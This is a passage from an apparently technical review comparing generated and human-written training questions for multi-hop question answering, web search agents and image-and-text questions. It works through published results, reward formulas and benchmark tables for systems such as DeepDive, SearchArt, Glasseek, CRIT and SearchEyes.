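Human-written examples may help partly because they resemble the tests, which people also wrote for the same datasets. Ashok and May checked this for claims by testing the student on a dataset it hadn't trained on. Scores still fell as the share of generated examples rose, so the benefit of human-written examples wasn't limited to the dataset they came from.

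In *Clearing the FoG*, training on graph-based questions worked better than training on the same number of questions from the benchmarks' own training sets, and training on a mixture of the two worked best.

How closely the training questions resembled the test may explain the apparent conflict between this result and Kabra and colleagues' finding that real questions work better. The generated questions in *Clearing the FoG* were about the same graph as the test and required the same search tool, whereas PhantomWiki's had little in common with its tests. In both cases, the training questions that were more like the test did at least as well as the others, regardless of who wrote them.

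In *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on generated questions that need long searches scored 16.5% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches. When trained instead on human-written questions, from HotpotQA and a single-hop set, it scored 3.0%. It averaged 8.2 searches per question after training on the generated questions and 1.4 after training on the human-written ones, which had probably taught it to stop too early. The two training sets may also have differed in size.

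Mixing sources of questions doesn't always help. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which covers mathematics, code and science, built training sets of 31,600 examples from the best one, two or more sources. Using more than two made the results worse, because each further source was weaker than the ones before it. Mixing human-written and generated questions should therefore help only if both are good or if each supplies something the other lacks, as MuSiQue's easier questions did for Goel and colleagues.

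### What the questions cost

PhantomWiki's questions cost almost nothing because an ordinary computer can write them by rule. Training on 10,000 of them took up to about 100 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is up to about $300, and training on 10,000 human-written questions would cost about the same. MuSiQue's workers earned roughly 44 cents per question, but anyone can now download the questions, so human-written data is also free for general questions about Wikipedia. Human-written data also trained better models in Kabra and colleagues' comparison.

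Questions that a language model writes take more computation. HopWeaver makes an average of 7.6 model calls per question. Choosing questions of the right difficulty can take more computation than writing them. Peng and colleagues ran eight attempts at each of 14,577 questions, with texts averaging about 44,700 tokens, which meant processing up to 5.2 billion input tokens. Human-written questions would need the same selection.

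Ashok and May estimated how many generated examples it takes to match a few human ones. They trained students on generated sets of different sizes and fitted the curve

score = a + b × log(number of generated examples)

They then added 200 human examples to a generated set and used the curve to find how many more generated examples would be needed to reach the same score without them. Dividing that number by 200 gives how many times as much a human example must cost as a generated one for the two options to cost the same.

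| Dataset | Generated examples that match 200 human ones (median) | Break-even price ratio |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 237 | 1.2 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA | 36,901 | 185 |

On WANLI, human examples are better value if each costs less than 85 times as much as a generated one. The estimates are rough, especially for FairyTaleQA, where the mean was 281,951. They also apply only to the first few human examples added to a large generated set.

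If WANLI's ratio held for multi-hop questions, 200 human-written ones at MuSiQue's price of 44 cents each ($88 in total) would be worth buying only when a generated question cost more than about half a cent. For questions written by lawyers, at the earlier estimate of $100 each ($20,000 in total), that threshold would be about $1.18. With FEVER's ratio, the threshold for the lawyers' questions would be about $84.

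## Training agents that search for answers

A search agent is a language model that can run web searches and open pages over many rounds. It needs to be trained on questions that take dozens of searches to answer, but most human-written questions in the standard datasets take only one or two.

### Hard to find, easy to check

A good question for a search agent has an answer that is hard to find but easy to check. One BrowseComp question asks for a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, once had help from ascetics, is known for his humour, and had a television show between the 1960s and 1980s with fewer than 50 episodes. Anyone with a candidate in mind could check these clues in minutes, but the clues make poor search queries.

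A long question can be easy if a single search reveals the answer. Deng and colleagues give an example that identifies a Canadian union leader by a city named after the grizzly bear, a glacial lake and a pickleball player with the same name. It also includes his remark that people want to work, not protest. By its second round, the agent had searched for that remark, and the results named him.

Their generator guards against this partly by combining separate records into one clue. If one page lists a singer's concert at a certain hall and another page lists a band's concert there, the clue is that both performed at the same venue, a fact that probably isn't on any page. Without such clues, an agent's accuracy on the questions rose from 64.2% to 67.3%. Removing the preference for obscure entities raised it to 72.0%, and leaving names and numbers exact instead of obfuscating them raised it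 to 78.8%. Obfuscation, which WebSailor also uses, therefore lowered accuracy the most.

### Recorded searches

Training a search agent can also use trajectories, which are records of what an agent searched for, what it read and what it concluded. Suppose the question is "A graduate of Tarn University founded a company that later bought another firm. What does that firm make?" A trajectory might look like this:

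| Reasoning | Action | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| I need founders who studied at Tarn | Search for "Tarn University alumni founders" | A page about Ada Novak, founder of Lumen Labs |
| Did her company buy another firm? | Search for "Lumen Labs acquisition" | A news story about Vireo |
| What does Vireo make? | Open Vireo's website | A catalogue of detectors |
| All the clues fit | Answer "detectors" | |

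In SFT, the student learns to reproduce the reasoning and actions. *SearchArt* (Mei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) excludes the third column from the training loss, so the student isn't trained to write web pages. A teacher model usually produces the trajectories, and researchers keep those that end in the right answer. *SearchArt* also discards any that have fewer than 3 rounds or more than 100, failures in over 20% of tool calls, or repetitive reasoning.

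In *Wikidata Search Traces*, Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues (2026) publicly released 10,235 trajectories of models exploring Wikidata. They wrote the multi-hop questions by replacing names with nested conditions. After each replacement, they checked that the answer was still unique and that every new condition was necessary.

In RL, the student has to search again in every attempt, which adds search fees. *LiteResearcher* (2026) reduces these fees by collecting about 22 million web pages in advance, using 220,000 searches that cost $220 in total. The student then searches the stored pages during RL, with no further search fees.

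### DeepDive

Lu and colleagues generated DeepDive's questions from two public graphs, one based on Wikipedia and the other on academic research. They sampled paths with the constrained walks described earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned each path, along with attributes such as dates and places, into a question with vague clues. To remove easy questions, they had GPT-4o try each one four times with a basic search tool and kept only those it failed every time.

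Faulty questions can pass this filter too. Deng and colleagues checked 50 of their draft questions that an agent could solve only after repair. Before the repair, only 72% had a unique answer. DeepDive's questions seem to have fewer faults, since a 2026 model, Qwen3.5-397B, gave the stated answer to 94% of a sample of 200. That result also shows how quickly such a filter goes out of date.

The pipeline produced 3,250 questions, of which 1,016 were for SFT and 2,234 for RL. Claude 4 Sonnet attempted the SFT questions with browsing tools, which gave 858 good trajectories. The main student was QwQ-32B. In RL, it made 16 attempts at each question and received

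reward = correctness − 0.1 × average similarity of its search queries

Correctness is 1 if the answer is right and every step is formatted properly, and 0 otherwise. The similarity of two queries is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. "Tarn University founder" and "Tarn University company founder" have a similarity of 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. An attempt with a correctness of 1 and an average similarity of 0.75 would receive 0.925.

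This penalty is small, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all 16 attempts fail, the advantages depend only on differences in query similarity, and the division scales them up to the usual size. The model then learns only to vary its queries. In practice, the penalty raised accuracy by about a fifth late in training and reduced tool calls by about 14%.

The table gives the student's accuracy at each stage, along with that of Claude 4 Sonnet using the same browsing tools.

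| Benchmark | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then RL | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1.3% | 9.5% | 15.3% | 14.7% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 14.5% | 23.0% | 29.7% | 30.8% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 27.0% | 48.5% | 51.8% | 53.0% |
| SEAL-0 (misleading search results) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 25.5% | 37.8% |

On BrowseComp, SFT added 8.2 points and RL added another 5.8. The trained student roughly matched its teacher on three of the four tests. RL helped a 9-billion-parameter student much less. Its BrowseComp score rose from 0.6% to 5.6% after SFT and to 6.3% after RL, and RL lowered its scores on BrowseComp-ZH and SEAL-0.

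### Replacing DeepDive's questions with HotpotQA's

Lu and colleagues tested whether the questions mattered by replacing them with HotpotQA questions, first in SFT and then in RL. They evaluated on 266 randomly chosen BrowseComp questions and the full versions of the other tests.

| Training of QwQ-32B | BrowseComp subset | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench | SEAL-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 14.5% | 27.0% | 4.5% |
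| SFT on HotpotQA | 4.9% | 13.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| SFT on graph questions | 7.5% | 19.0% | 45.5% | 25.2% |
| SFT on graph questions, RL on HotpotQA | 9.2% | 22.7% | 47.0% | 21.6% |
| SFT and RL on graph questions | 12.0% | 29.7% | 50.0% | 25.5% |

Training on the graph questions gave better results than training on HotpotQA questions in all eight comparisons. On the BrowseComp subset, SFT on recorded searches added 5.6 points with the graph questions and 3.0 with HotpotQA questions, so the choice of questions accounts for 2.6 points. In RL, it accounts for 2.8 of the 4.5 points gained. Each of these gaps is less than two standard errors, and some of the SFT scores differ from those in the main results, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than the exact sizes.

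HotpotQA's questions are human-written but also much easier, so the experiment doesn't show that questions generated from a graph are better than those people write. In a second experiment, annotators working with OpenAI's o3 wrote 3,272 hard questions on BrowseComp's nine topics. The student trained on these scored 11.4% on BrowseComp after SFT and 22.2% after RL, about seven points more than with the graph questions. (Elsewhere in the paper, the final score is 20.8%.) The annotators' questions were modelled on the test, which probably helped. On SEAL-0, the student trained on them scored 23.0%, slightly below the 25.5% it scored with the graph questions.

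### SearchArt

Mei and colleagues, at Huawei Cloud, build their own graph from the web. They start from obscure entities that have few links but well-connected neighbourhoods. An agent searches for facts about an entity, extracts relations with their sources, looks for gaps such as a missing step in a sequence of events, and searches again. A program then merges different names for the same entity and samples small parts of the graph.

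To find the parts most likely to give hard questions, they rank them by structure and by how widely the evidence is spread. The structural score uses the average number of links per node, the depth (steps from the starting node) and the width (number of parallel branches). Their formula for the spread of evidence is

dispersion = standard deviation of facts per source ÷ mean facts per source

They misinterpret a high value from the formula as a sign that the agent will need many sources. The table compares the formula with a simpler measure on eight facts. The simpler measure is similar to one that Deng and colleagues use.

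| Where the eight facts come from | SearchArt's formula | Sources ÷ facts |
|---|---|---|
| Eight pages with one fact each | 0 | 1 |
| Four pages with two each | 0 | 0.5 |
| Four pages with five, one, one and one | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| One page with all eight | 0 | 0.125 |

The formula gives the same score to the most and least scattered evidence, and a higher score when a single page dominates. If the team's code matches the printed formula, this part of the ranking may favour easier questions.

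A language model writes a question from each selected part of the graph, then makes it harder by adding entities and facts from the same part. Three rounds of attempts sort the results:

1. A baseline model answers several times without tools. The question passes only if every attempt fails.
2. The same model tries again with search tools. Questions that it solves in at most half its attempts get priority.
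3. A stronger agent tries those questions. The question survives if at least one attempt gives the stated answer.

The pipeline also shows trajectories from the hardest surviving questions to the model as it writes the next batch. The third check removes many faulty questions, but a question with two valid answers can pass once the agent happens to give the expected answer.

SFT uses trajectories from three larger Qwen models. RL then rewards correct answers, proper tool calls and searches of a suitable length. The length reward is highest when the agent uses 20% to 70% of its permitted rounds and negative below 10% or above 80%. With a limit of 100 rounds, an agent that answers correctly after five rounds would still receive a negative length reward.

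Penalising short searches may be a mistake. Lu and colleagues had DeepDive answer each question in the BrowseComp subset eight times. Choosing the most common answer raised accuracy from 12.0% to 18.8%, and choosing the one that took the fewest tool calls raised it to 24.8%. A short search often meant that the agent had found what it needed.

The student, Qwen3.5-27B, improved on all five tests:

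| Benchmark | Before | After | Who measured the "before" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 61.0% | 70.1% | Qwen |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 62.1% | 74.4% | Qwen |
| WideSearch | 61.1% | 64.0% | Qwen |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 58.4% | 63.5% | SearchArt's team |
| DeepResearch Bench | 44.7 | 52.6 | SearchArt's team |

Three of the gains may therefore include differences in the test set-up. SearchArt's agent has a tool that scores the evidence for its answer, and it can answer only if the score exceeds 90 out of 100. The agent also deletes its search history and starts again when its context window is nearly full. In the same paper's table, this kind of context management raises other models' BrowseComp scores by 11 to 16 points, more than SearchArt's whole gain.

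Mei and colleagues report no ablation that shows how much the questions contributed. They give no score after SFT alone and none for a student trained on other questions. Their training data also included questions based on research reports and on real users' requests, so even the combined gain isn't due only to the graph.

### Separating questions, recorded searches and RL

Two other studies give a better idea of what each part contributes. Deng and colleagues used only SFT, on 40,000 trajectories from a DeepSeek model. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) used SFT followed by RL, with questions built from trees of clues found on the web. Each main clue fits several candidates, but only one candidate fits them all. The table shows BrowseComp scores.

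| Study and student | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 62.9% | 83.3% | – |
| Deng and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | 57.4% | 75.2% | – |
| Deng and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | 53.2% | 74.4% | – |
| Pang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | 18.3% | 55.5% | 61.6% |

The same untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 57.4% in one study and 18.3% in the other. The studies used different tools and search limits, and Deng and colleagues let the agent start over up to five times. Scores from different papers are therefore weak evidence of whose training data is better. Chenene and colleagues found that tools alone can have a large effect. On 100 Wikidata questions, an untrained Qwen3.8-27B scored 60 when it read all the search results directly and 74 when it processed them with code.

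Within each study, SFT on recorded searches brought most of the improvement. In Glasseek, SFT added about 37 of the 43 points gained. Deng and colleagues' largest student came within about a point of its teacher (84.4%) without any RL. But SFT gains reflect both the questions and the copying of a strong teacher.

Deng and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the questions. In the matched comparison described earlier, training on their questions beat training on older public ones by 3.2 points. They also trained three copies of the 4-billion-parameter model on different versions of their own questions. The copy trained on questions with all six controls against shortcuts scored 61.9% on BrowseComp. Removing three of the controls lowered the score to 58.1%, and removing all six lowered it to 54.9%. The seven-point drop is too large to be noise in the test, although some of it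 may come from shorter searches in the training data. These experiments show that hard questions with few shortcuts are useful for training, whether or not they come from a ready-made graph.

RL can also make a search agent worse. In Glasseek, ordinary RL lowered the BrowseComp score from 55.5% to 47.0%. Pang and colleagues attribute the drop to searches exceeding the model's context limit. Letting the agent summarise its progress and continue brought the score back to 55.0%.

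However, summaries split a search into fragments, and averaging the training loss within each fragment gives too much weight to short ones. If a search has fragments of 9,000 and 1,000 tokens, each token in the second counts nine times as much. Pang and colleagues correct this by multiplying each fragment's advantage by

tokens in the fragment ÷ tokens in the whole search

With this correction, the score rose to 61.6%, 6.1 points above SFT. The gain over SFT is less than two standard errors on the 200 questions used, but the corrected method also beat SFT on the other four tests, by 4.5 to 15.8 points.

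### BrowseComp scores in late 2026

DeepDive's 15.3% was competitive for an open model in 2025, but the untrained Qwen model in SearchArt already scored four times as much. By October 2026, the leaderboard run by Steel.dev listed six systems above 90%:

| System | BrowseComp |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra (four agents in parallel) | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 91.2% |
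| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol match those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. Smaller models have improved too. AREX-2 scored 84.0% with 27 billion parameters, the same number as SearchArt, though it starts from a newer Qwen model.

Some of this progress comes from remembering answers or finding them online rather than from better searching. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp's questions with no search at all, so it may search on those questions only to confirm what it remembers. Agents can also come across the benchmark's answers online. When Pang and colleagues blocked sites and files that contained them, five agents' scores fell by 0.1 to 5.1 points. GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% on BrowseComp but 34.7% on LoHoSearch.

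### How much agent training data comes from graphs

Lu and colleagues report that the open models GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 used both DeepDive's graph questions and the annotators' questions, but they don't report what share of the training data these made up. Of the 68,231 SFT trajectories in *LiteResearcher*, 52.8% came from its main synthesis pipeline, 40.2% from public question sets, and 7.1% (about 4,800) from multi-hop questions generated from a knowledge graph built from web pages. The total share from graphs could be higher, because public question sets for search agents often include graph-based questions such as DeepDive's.

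## Questions that combine images and text

Some questions need a fact from a picture as well as facts from text. A question might show a photograph of Ada Novak and ask, "What does the firm that this person's company acquired make?" The solver has to recognise her before it can follow the path to the answer, detectors.

### Graphs that contain pictures

A scene graph links the objects in a single image and can record their attributes, such as colour. A photo of Novak's office might give the triple (laptop, on, desk), with "silver" as the laptop's colour.

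Researchers can also attach photographs to the nodes of an ordinary knowledge graph. *VISPATH* (2026) uses the photos that Wikidata links to entities. Its 2,000 test questions have two to four hops, and each identifies the starting entity only by its picture.

Pictures add faults that text-only questions don't have:

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The scene graph calls the laptop a tablet | A question about the tablet has no answer in the photo |
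| Missing object | The scene graph lists one laptop, but the photo shows two | "What colour is the laptop?" has two answers |
| Unnecessary picture | The question asks the colour of a banana | A model can guess "yellow" without looking |
| Wrong photograph | The photo attached to Lumen Labs shows Orlec's town hall | A solver that recognises the building starts from the wrong node |

### How CLEVR and GQA limited guessing

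A serious problem with early datasets of human-written questions was that many questions could be answered without the picture. Johnson and colleagues give the example "What covers the ground?", which people tend to ask about photos of snow, so a model can guess the answer from the question alone. In the popular dataset VQA 1.0, models given no images answered about half the questions correctly.

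CLEVR avoided wrong labels by generating a random scene graph of three to ten simple shapes and then drawing the picture from it. To limit guessing, it selected questions so that the possible answers to each type of question were about equally common. A model that saw only the questions scored about the same as random guessing, with about 12.5% on questions about the eight colours and about 50% on questions about the two sizes.

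The program also rejected questions with unnecessary clues. "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" is a poor question if the scene has only one cube, because the solver can ignore the sphere. The question has no single answer if several cubes are to the right of the sphere.

*GQA* used real photographs, so it depended on scene graphs that people had written. It removed doubtful links, generated 22 million questions and kept 1.7 million with a more even spread of answers. It left the most common answers somewhat more frequent than the rest, to reflect the real world. A model that saw only the questions still scored 41.1%, compared with 54.1% for the best model and 89.3% for people. Most of its correct answers were to questions with two possible answers, where it scored 61.9%, compared with 22.7% on open questions.

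### CRIT: chains that cross between text and pictures

A question about a single photo rarely needs any text. Sung, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CRIT*, built questions that need both, using GQA's photos and scene graphs:

1. A program picks one to six photos. It keeps only the objects that an attribute or relation identifies uniquely, and puts them in one graph.
2. A language model invents people, ideas and other things connected with these objects, then invents relations among them. These relations link the photos.
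3. The model writes passages about the invented facts, in styles such as a diary or a news article. The passages leave out the objects' attributes, so the reader has to look at the photos for those.
4. The program samples a chain of one to five links that includes both text and image nodes and ends at an object in a photo. The answer is the object's name or one of its attributes.
5. The model turns the chain into a question and a reasoning trace.

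One question asks for the colour of the object that symbolises the concept a student, Elara Myles, is studying. One passage identifies the concept as digital autonomy, another identifies its symbol as a laptop, and a photo shows that the laptop is silver.

The pipeline also covers video frames and scientific papers. For video frames, it uses captions to build the graph. For papers, a model extracts what the text reports about each figure or table, and a program deletes the sentences that overlap with the extracted facts, so the reader has to get those facts from the figure or table.

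As a further check, three language models try to answer each question with only the text part of the graph, then with only the image part. The pipeline rejects a question if all three succeed with either part alone. This rule is lenient. If each model had an independent 50% chance of guessing the answer from the text, the question would fail the text-only check just one time in eight.

The design still works fairly well. Without the images, GPT-4o's exact-match score on CRIT fell from 28.0% to 10.5%. On MultimodalQA, an older dataset about Wikipedia text, tables and images, it fell only from 48.8% to 42.9%.

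Ambiguity is a bigger problem. The pipeline uses only text models, so it doesn't check the scene graph against the photo. Twelve annotators reviewed the candidate test questions and kept 41%. They rejected the rest mostly because the questions had several valid answers or subjective ones. Nobody reviewed the 269,467 training questions, and more than half of them might fail the same review.

### What training on CRIT improved

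Sung and colleagues trained two models with SFT and tested them on CRIT's 1,607 reviewed questions. The table gives exact-match scores before and after training.

| Model and prompt | Photos | Video frames | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reasoning first | 28.3 → 58.6% | 24.0 → 38.8% | 6.8 → 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answering directly | 27.7 → 61.0% | 35.0 → 38.8% | 11.0 → 14.4% |
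| Idefics2-8B, reasoning first | 18.3 → 54.1% | 20.2 → 31.2% | 3.4 → 12.3% |
| Idefics2-8B, answering directly | 15.7 → 54.9% | 28.4 → 34.4% | 2.9 → 15.4% |

The gains on photos are large with either prompt. On video frames, Qwen gained 14.8 points when it reasoned first but only 3.8 when it answered directly, because the untrained model did much worse when asked to reason. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from learning to reason in the expected format.

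More hops didn't consistently make the questions harder. The trained Qwen model scored 46.9% on two-hop questions and 49.0% on five-hop ones. Sung and colleagues explain that the extra hops are mostly in the text, which models read well. The mix of sources also matters, since none of the five-hop questions come from scientific papers, the hardest source. In 55% of the 75 GPT-4o errors the researchers examined, the model had looked for the evidence in the wrong place, such as the wrong image or paragraph.

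To test on external benchmarks, they trained Idefics2-8B on Mantis-Instruct, a general set of 837,000 examples with several images each. They then tried adding either CRIT or the same number of examples from SPIQA, which has single-hop questions about scientific papers.

| Training data | MultimodalQA | FCMR (financial reports) | VEGA (images within long texts) | BLINK (visual perception) | MuirBench (several images) |
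|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4 | 40.5 | 31.4 | 45.2 | 26.2 |
| Mantis-Instruct | 27.3 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 45.7 | 33.1 |
| Mantis-Instruct and SPIQA | 29.2 | 47.5 | 28.4 | 46.4 | 34.9 |
| Mantis-Instruct and CRIT | 30.0 | 50.5 | 35.1 | 47.6 | 32.6 |

Adding CRIT raised the MultimodalQA score by 2.7 points, but adding SPIQA raised it by 1.9, so most of CRIT's gain didn't depend on multi-hop questions. CRIT's lead over SPIQA was larger on FCMR (3.0 points) and VEGA (6.7). The VEGA result is weak evidence that training on CRIT improved the ability to combine images and text, because GPT-4o scored about the same on VEGA with and without the images. The FCMR result is the best evidence that this skill carried over from the training data.

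The method doesn't depend on hand-made scene graphs. Sung and colleagues added about 125,000 examples labeled by other models, whose labels are less accurate than hand-made ones. The Qwen model's score rose from 58.6% to 62.6% on photos and from 38.8% to 45.6% on video frames.

### SearchEyes: starting a search from a photograph

*SearchEyes* trains agents to identify something in a photo and then search for facts about it. Its graph combines Wikidata triples with Wikipedia text and images. With hubs removed, the graph has about 1.2 million entities and 5.8 million triples. About 340,000 of the entities have an image that passed a quality filter.

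Half the sampled paths have four hops, 30% have three and 20% have five. Each path starts from an entity with a usable image. It is meant to alternate between "perception" hops, which require recognising something in a picture, and "knowledge" hops, which require a text search. If the last relation could lead to several entities, the program adds a clue that only the intended answer fits. For example, if Lumen Labs had acquired two companies, the clue might be that the intended one makes detectors.

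The requirement for at least two perception hops is weaker than it sounds. The agent receives only the starting photo, its image search works only on parts of that photo, and all its tools return text. If a later entity on the path isn't visible in the photo, the agent has to find it through text, even if the graph has a picture of it.

A printed example also shows how easily a question can make its picture unnecessary. The photo shows the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao, and the question asks for the most prestigious architecture prize its architect has received. Anyone who knows that the Pritzker is the field's best-known prize can guess the answer without seeing the photo or identifying the architect. The question also describes the museum as titanium-clad and part of an international network, which may be enough to identify it.

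GPT-4o wrote 22,000 questions, 10,000 for SFT and 12,000 for RL. It then attempted each SFT question eight times, using a search tool that tripled the relevance scores of pages about entities on the path and another model that summarised the results. The student would have neither aid. About 42% of the attempts reached the right answer, which gave about 30,000 recorded searches for SFT. In these records, the researchers replaced the summaries with the original search results.

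### Using the path during RL

The RL method compares attempts that found the same entity on the path. Suppose two of eight attempts at the Ada Novak question succeed. Four attempts found Lumen Labs, including both successful ones. In ordinary GRPO, each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58. Among the four that found Lumen Labs, half succeeded, so each failure has an advantage of −1. *SearchEyes* combines the two:

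final advantage = 0.3 × advantage among all attempts + 0.7 × advantage among attempts that found the entity

For a failed attempt that found Lumen Labs, this gives −0.87 from that step on, while the earlier steps keep −0.58. The method therefore puts more of the blame on what the agent did after finding Lumen Labs, and doesn't reward the finding in itself. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised the average score on four external benchmarks from 57.8% to 61.8%.

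Training raised the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on six external benchmarks from 44.7% to 59.3%, and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 51.1% to 68.1%. The larger model scored 6.2 points higher than OpenSearch-VL-32B, the best earlier open model in the comparison. Some of that lead may come from starting with a newer Qwen model.

On the pipeline's own test of 1,000 questions, the scores rose from 3.8% to 18.6% and from 5.1% to 24.3%. GPT-5 scored 5.4%. The low scores may be partly due to ambiguous questions. The instructions require each question to hide the relations on the path and give only a general hint about one of them, so a question that followed this rule closely could have many correct answers.

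### How much the graph adds

*SearchEyes* compares several sources of training questions for the 9-billion-parameter model. The scores are averages over the same four external benchmarks.

| Training questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.2% |
| Written by GPT-4o without a graph | 49.2% |
| From paths through Wikipedia | 53.5% |
| From the graph, without the shortcut filters | 54.1% |
| From the graph, with all filters | 61.8% |

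The full pipeline scored 12.6 points higher than questions GPT-4o wrote without a graph. Removing the shortcut filters lowered the score by 7.7 points, so filtering could explain more than half the gap. Questions written without a graph also have no recorded path for the RL method to use, which could explain up to 4.0 points of the gap even if the questions themselves were no better.

In *R1-SyntheticVL*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) got good results without a knowledge graph. Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, write new problems based on an example or a description of a task, and an image generator draws the pictures. All four then try to solve each problem. The pipeline rejects a problem if none of them gives the stated answer, and uses problems that only some of them solve as guides for writing harder ones.

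This check can miss serious faults. The image generator may draw a shape that contradicts the question, such as a triangle with a gap in it, but the problem still passes if a model gets the stated answer from the text alone. DeepSeek-R1 can't read images, so any problem it solves from the question alone doesn't need its picture. A wrong answer can also pass if the model that wrote it makes the same mistake again.

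Even so, RL on 20,000 of these problems raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, from 68.2% to 75.6%. Using the image generator without the group of models gave 70.8%. In a smaller experiment, training on 2,000 generated problems gave 73.3%, compared with 72.2% for 2,000 problems from an existing dataset, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A graph probably matters less for such problems, because the answer follows from the numbers and shapes given. A photo of a museum doesn't show who designed it, so a question about the architect needs a reliable source of facts.

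*HopChain* shows that training on chained questions can help even without a knowledge graph. One model finds the objects in a photo, and another writes a question in which each step depends on the previous one. Several people solve each question independently, and the researchers keep it only if everyone gets the same number. Adding these questions to existing RL data improved scores on 20 of 24 benchmarks for each of two models. On five benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 70.4 when trained with the full chains, 66.7 with chains cut in half, and 64.3 with single-hop questions.

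### Comparisons with human-annotated image questions

*GQA* includes an early comparison of training on its generated questions with training on VQA, whose questions people wrote. On VQA, a model scored 52.1% after training on GQA and 68.3% after training on VQA. On GQA, the scores were 39.8% after training on VQA and 54.1% after training on GQA. Each training set gave the higher score on its own test, as in several of the text-only studies.

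In *FM2DS*, Abaskohi, Gella and colleagues (2024) trained models on generated questions and tested them on benchmarks made by people. GPT models wrote the questions about Wikipedia pages that shared a topic or a hyperlink, and the pipeline discarded any question answerable from text, images or tables alone. The researchers compared these questions with training questions from MultimodalQA, which combines templates with human writing, and WebQA, which people wrote. The table shows exact-match scores averaged across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

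| Test and number of training examples | Human-annotated | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, 5,000 | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| MultimodalQA, 10,000 | 75.3% | 76.3% |
| WebQA, 5,000 | 74.5% | 78.4% |
| WebQA, 10,000 | 80.5% | 82.8% |

The generated data did better in all four comparisons, but its lead shrank as the training sets grew. Abaskohi and colleagues also report cases where a smaller generated set beat the full human-annotated set. For each model, they list the smallest generated set that did so, which makes these cases less informative than the four comparisons.

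The generated examples also came with search queries, written by GPT-4o, that show how to find the evidence. The researchers tested the effect of removing these queries on one model, InternVL-2-8B. Trained on 5,000 generated questions and checked answers without the queries, it scored 68.0% on MultimodalQA and 74.6% on WebQA, compared with 69.4% and 78.2% when trained on the human-annotated sets. The advantage of the generated data therefore seems to come from the queries, which researchers could also add to human-written questions.
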